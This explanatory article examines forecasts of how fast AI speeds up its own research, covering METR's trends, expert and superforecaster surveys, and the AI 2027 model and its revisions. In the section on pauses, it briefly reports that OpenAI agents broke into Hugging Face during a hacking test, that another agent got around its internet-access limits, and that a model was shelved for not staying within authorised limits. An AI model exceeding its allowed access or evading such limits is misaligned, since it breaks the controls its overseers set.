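The public trend also looks steadier because it leaves out Anthropic's newest models. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi writes that without the unreleased models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept their old pace.

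A faster rate of progress raises forecasts by more with each year ahead, unlike a one-off jump. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. A one-off jump of five points would add five points to every later forecast. A rate 1.9 times as high would add 13.5 points after one year and 40.5 after three. Results from the unreleased models fit the faster rate better, but they cover only a few months.

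### Pauses and withheld models

Training pauses in 2026 will make the next readings harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that this pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer.

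A short pause has little effect on an annual trend. If an index rises by 15 points a year, two weeks without progress reduce the year's gain by about 0.6 points, and a month reduces it by about 1.25. The loss may be smaller because researchers can work on other things during the pause and use the waiting compute later. But repeated pauses would add up, and a forecaster who saw the trend flatten might conclude that AI had failed to speed up research when companies had chosen to do less of it.

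Withheld models can distort the public trend more. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Infobae reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 18 November.

Suppose companies normally release a model one month after they finish it, and their internal progress stays at 15 points a year. If the delay grows to four months over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress, and the index rises by about 11 points. If the delay then shrinks back to one month over the next year, the index rises by almost 19 points. The public trend would show a slowdown and then an acceleration, although research had moved at the same speed throughout.

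METR's tracker has this weakness because it covers public models, and METR sometimes skips a release or takes a while to test it. Plotting each model by the date its training finished would correct for uneven delays, but companies rarely publish those dates. It also wouldn't help with models they never release.

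## How forecasts with and without the acceleration have fared

Forecasters can't yet tell from trend lines how much AI speeds up its own development, so they have had to rely on judgment. Some have assigned a probability to the acceleration, and a few have included it in models of AI progress. Enough time has passed to check several of these forecasts, along with others that didn't explicitly account for the acceleration.

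### A pilot survey in 2025

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

Effective compute accounts for both larger training runs and better algorithms. To compare two models, METR asks how much more compute it would have taken to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms.

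The event is less extreme than a tripling of today's pace, because the comparison period ends before progress sped up in 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. Tripling that rate gives about 24 points a year, which is 1.6 times the rate since then. This conversion is rough, because index points may not correspond to effective compute in the same way throughout.

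The median expert gave the event a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that seeing AI do this would settle most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters, and both groups ended near one in five. The median forecaster therefore thought that AI would probably not triple the pace of progress even if it could outperform people at month-long research. The superforecasters' answers also suggest that they doubted AI would gain this ability in time. A forecaster who gives the acceleration an 18% chance if AI has the ability, and an 8% chance overall, can give the ability itself at most a 44% chance (8/18).

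The groups still disagreed under other conditions. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. High scores on research tasks that take a day hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

Eighteen people are too few to support a much stronger conclusion than this. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one person could shift it by changing their answer. METR says the experts do not represent AI specialists in general, and participants may have understood the question differently. Nobody can score the forecast yet, because the last two-year period that counts runs from January 2027 to December 2028.

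### Benchmark forecasts from a larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked the panel to predict the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

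That score came from solving five of 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had solved. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about one time in twenty, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the forecast's error. But 15 problems are too few to show how far ahead of the forecast AI really was.

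The panel's forecast of time horizons was also too low. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May. Even if it doubled only every 196 days, the rate METR measured from 2019 onwards, it would have passed 3.4 hours within another month.

This last calculation shows why the misses are poor evidence that AI's help with research caused them. A forecaster who assumed no acceleration and extended the trend from May would have predicted about 6.6 hours for December. The programming forecast failed too soon for growth in AI's help to have made much difference. In both cases, the panel seems to have underestimated the ordinary pace of progress, as the participants in the institute's 2022 tournament did.

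### What AI researchers expected to see

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 and asked what would convince them that AI was taking over AI research. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and gradually moves on to running whole research projects.

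Participants disagreed more about how hard that path would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often thought having good ideas would be harder for AI.

The table compares some of the milestones they named with events up to November 2026.

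| Milestone | Has it occurred? |
|---|---|
| Success in mathematics olympiads | Yes, in July 2025, just before the interviews |
| Thousands of lines of correct code | Largely, where a computer can check the code |
| Companies keeping their strongest models to themselves | Yes, at least for months at a time |
| AI discovering new algorithms | Partly, though many were small changes to published methods |
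| A 40-hour time horizon | Unclear, because METR's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours |
| Researchers becoming ten times as productive | Only in informal polls of Anthropic's staff |
| Companies no longer needing human researchers | No |

The clearest successes are in coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check, so they do little to settle the dispute about ideas. Participants mostly expected companies to hold models back to protect a competitive advantage, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

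Most of these milestones came without dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. One participant suggested that the 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until about May 2027. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the sample may lean towards people who take the subject seriously, although Field and colleagues deliberately looked for sceptics.

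### How AI 2027 built in the acceleration

*AI 2027* makes much more specific predictions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), one of its authors said the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time they published it, the scenario's dates were earlier than the authors' own medians.

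In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe the model behind the acceleration. They define four milestones and estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next without AI's help. They then divide that time by a multiplier for how much faster AI makes the work. The multiplier applies only to progress from better methods, with training compute held fixed, so it is larger than the resulting speed-up in overall progress.

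| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

A superhuman coder matches the best human coder at the programming that AI research requires, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at research than any person, and artificial superintelligence is far better at every kind of mental work. In the model, 118 years of human research takes 13 months in total.

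In the first step, for example, human researchers alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during this step. If it grows by the same proportion with each year's worth of human-only work, the step goes as follows.

| Human-only work | Multiplier during this work | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
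| Year 2 | 7.5 to 11.2 | 1.3 months |
| Year 3 | 11.2 to 16.7 | 0.9 months |
| Year 4 | 16.7 to 25 | 0.6 months |
| Total | | 4.8 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of about four months, partly because it assumes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. If the multipliers were 2 and 10 instead, the same four years of work would take a year.

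The multipliers are mostly guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but expect research to speed up only about fivefold because experiments take time and people still choose them. They reach this figure by multiplying estimates of several smaller gains: 1.5 to 3 from concentrating chips on the best projects, 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from wasting less compute, and 1.1 to 1.5 from making experiments more informative. They then reduce the result by up to a fifth because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. This gives about 5.8, and they settle on 5.

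For the superhuman AI researcher, this method gave a multiplier of 417, which seemed too high to them. They chose 25 instead because two methods based on surveys gave 24 and 26. The surveys were small and informal, and one had only six respondents.

### Objections to the model

Critics have used Amdahl's law to argue that the multipliers are too high, since some research tasks will be hard to automate. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments. If researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, progress triples even if nobody works any faster. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on AI having better research taste than people, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly because of poor judgement.

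Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for limited compute. They estimate that researchers working 30 times as fast, with the same chips, would make progress only about seven times as fast. Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 on labour gives nearly the same figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore disagree with more cautious forecasters less about compute than about the amount and quality of the labour AI will supply.

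Their assumption about diminishing returns matters even more. They suppose that it takes ten years of human-only research to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company. Five more years make it a superhuman AI researcher, so total research grows by half. They define the next gap as twice as large, so total research must grow by half two more times, from 15 years to nearly 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table. If the first gap took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years for the second.

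These figures imply that each doubling of total research effort produces about four doublings in the value of AI's research. Tom Davidson estimated 1.2 doublings at the time, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expected about one or fewer, which would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. At one doubling, the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher would need about 1,200 years of human research. Even if AI made research 25 to 250 times faster, this step would take about 19 years instead of under four months.

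Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the lower estimates mostly measure how little compute new algorithms need to match old results. They think this misses abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a value of 4. Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and they later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

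### How the scenario fared in 2025

The AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
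| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |

The authors calculated the overall grade by averaging across categories, because seven of their 15 predictions concerned compute. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the scenario's central model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph the authors had published, which contained an error.

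The forecast of AI's effect on research scored much lower, at 17%, mostly because the authors had changed their estimate of the starting point. AI Futures Project explains that when it published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet released the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. After seeing the trial, the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one author stressed that they had revised their estimate of the size of AI's help more than their estimate of its growth rate.

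The scenario places the takeoff in 2027. If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, however, they thought progress was closer to 75% of the predicted pace, and in August they estimated 70% to 90%.

### The forecasts of 2026

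The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Their new model focused on the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's new tasks and newly tested models had shown faster growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

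By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's and Lifland's were later, at January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also introduced a method that relies on AI's measured help instead of the time horizon. The method subtracts 1 from the coding speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder. This date is sensitive to the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. If the present speed-up is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the same method gives the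 spring of 2030.

METR's November report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecasts far more than they had in any of these revisions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they interpret the report as showing that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Taking 80% of a doubling in speed gives 1.8 if the 80% is a share of the added speed, or 1.74 on a logarithmic scale, which is close to their figure. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

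All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. They tried several methods, and the results differ more than this conclusion suggests.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
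| Keeping only runs of the model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small share of runs in which the August model produced the result METR reported, and in most of those runs AI already had unusually good research taste. A model that gave the true outcome a chance of under 4% may have the wrong structure, in which case the few runs that matched aren't a reliable guide to what comes next. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the model forecast slower progress. They looked for the source of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

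Most of the change in their forecasts depends on one uncertain estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 on a logarithmic scale, AI's effect is between 1.2 and 2.4. METR also says much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much", and that METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

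thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers the move towards earlier dates correct but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks that forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, because the companies had already described their progress in similar terms.

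Naam disagrees more fundamentally. He extends his criticism of METR's trend to *AI 2027* and argues that the gap between such forecasts and real research is widening. He uses little evidence from Anthropic because it has not published data comparable to OpenAI's and Google's. Both sides could be right, since they are looking at different companies and different measures.

### Comparing the errors

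The panel's benchmark forecasts were too low, and *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 were mostly too high. AI's help with research explains little of either error, so the errors are weak evidence that leaving out that help makes forecasts too low or that including it makes them too high. The panel's forecasts would have been too low even if progress had kept to its old trend.

*AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast mainly because it assumed too high a starting speed. In the scenario, AI multiplied the pace of software progress by about 1.1 in April 2025 and 1.3 by December. Suppose the multiplier averaged 1.2 and AI actually contributed nothing. If better methods account for half of all progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, that mistake alone would have made the true pace about 91% of the predicted one. It was actually 65%, so removing the acceleration would have corrected only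 about a quarter of the shortfall.

The size of a forecast error also depends on how it is measured. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone expected in two years arrives 13 months late. The panel's median expert was wrong by about five years on LiveCodeBench Pro, but this was a single small benchmark, and one new model could make a large difference.

Forecasts of benchmark scores and of AI's commercial value can err in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project reports that participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025 predicted a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual best was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. A forecaster who scored her own survey answers in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found the same pattern. Epoch AI's review advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response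 to the overly high benchmark forecasts.

The November surprise is different because it concerns the acceleration itself. Lifland and colleagues had explicitly modelled AI's help with research and still thought a 1.7-fold effect very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected at most a 1.3-fold effect for the year, and thezvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If METR's estimate is right, even people who studied the feedback closely underestimated how soon it would become large. This is the best example so far of the new kind of underprediction, but it covers only one company and a few months.

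### Ways to include the acceleration in a forecast

Forecasters can treat the acceleration as a separate scenario and give it a probability, as the 2025 pilot did. Suppose an index has risen by 15 points a year, so the trend predicts a gain of 30 over two years. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that progress will average 1.7 times the trend, for a gain of 51, and a 70% chance that it will stay on trend. The expected gain is about 36 points, but the median is still 30, so a forecast that gives only the median would not reflect the possible acceleration.

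Averages are less useful for quantities that grow exponentially. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years on trend, but about 1,180-fold at 1.7 times the pace. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is nearly 400-fold, far from either outcome. Reporting both outcomes with their probabilities is clearer.

A forecaster who doesn't believe in two distinct outcomes can raise the upper end of the range instead, and the pilot gives a rough guide to how far. Its threefold acceleration corresponds to about 24 index points a year, or 48 over two years. A forecaster who shares the experts' view would give a gain of at least 48 points a 20% chance, and one who shares the superforecasters' view would give it 8%. The lower end need not rise with the upper end, because it should also reflect the chance that compute or other inputs weaken.

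The third approach multiplies the trend by an estimate of AI's effect and revises that estimate as measurements arrive. The forecast gain is

trend rate × years × (expected speed-up / speed-up already in the trend)

For example, a forecaster might start with a speed-up of 1.2 relative to the trend, based on the answers from OpenAI's staff, and then learn that Lifland and colleagues derived 1.7 from METR's report. Weighting the two equally on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.43, which raises the two-year forecast from 36 points to 43. METR's figure applies to a trend fitted to the years before the acceleration, so a trend line that includes 2026 needs a smaller correction.

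This approach makes the best use of new evidence, but measurement errors directly affect the forecast. *AI 2027* started from an estimate of AI's help that METR's first trial soon contradicted. New evidence can change estimates of the multiplier's future growth as well as its present level. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's 50% horizon on easy-to-check software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when its author had expected a factor of four. He concluded that AI was already more useful than he had thought, and raised his forecast of the pace of progress for the rest of the year.

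A forecast can also calculate the multiplier instead of assuming a fixed number. In the full model behind the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the growth of effective compute depends on AI's help with research, as well as on trends in human labour and computing power. The model now also includes the time needed to train each new AI system, since better methods can't help with research until a company has trained a system that uses them. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

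None of these adjustments accounts for a decision to slow down. Lifland and colleagues estimated their dates assuming that companies move as fast as they can, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. If a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of being reached in 2027 without a pause, and that there is a 25% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, they should forecast 45% (0.75 × 60%).
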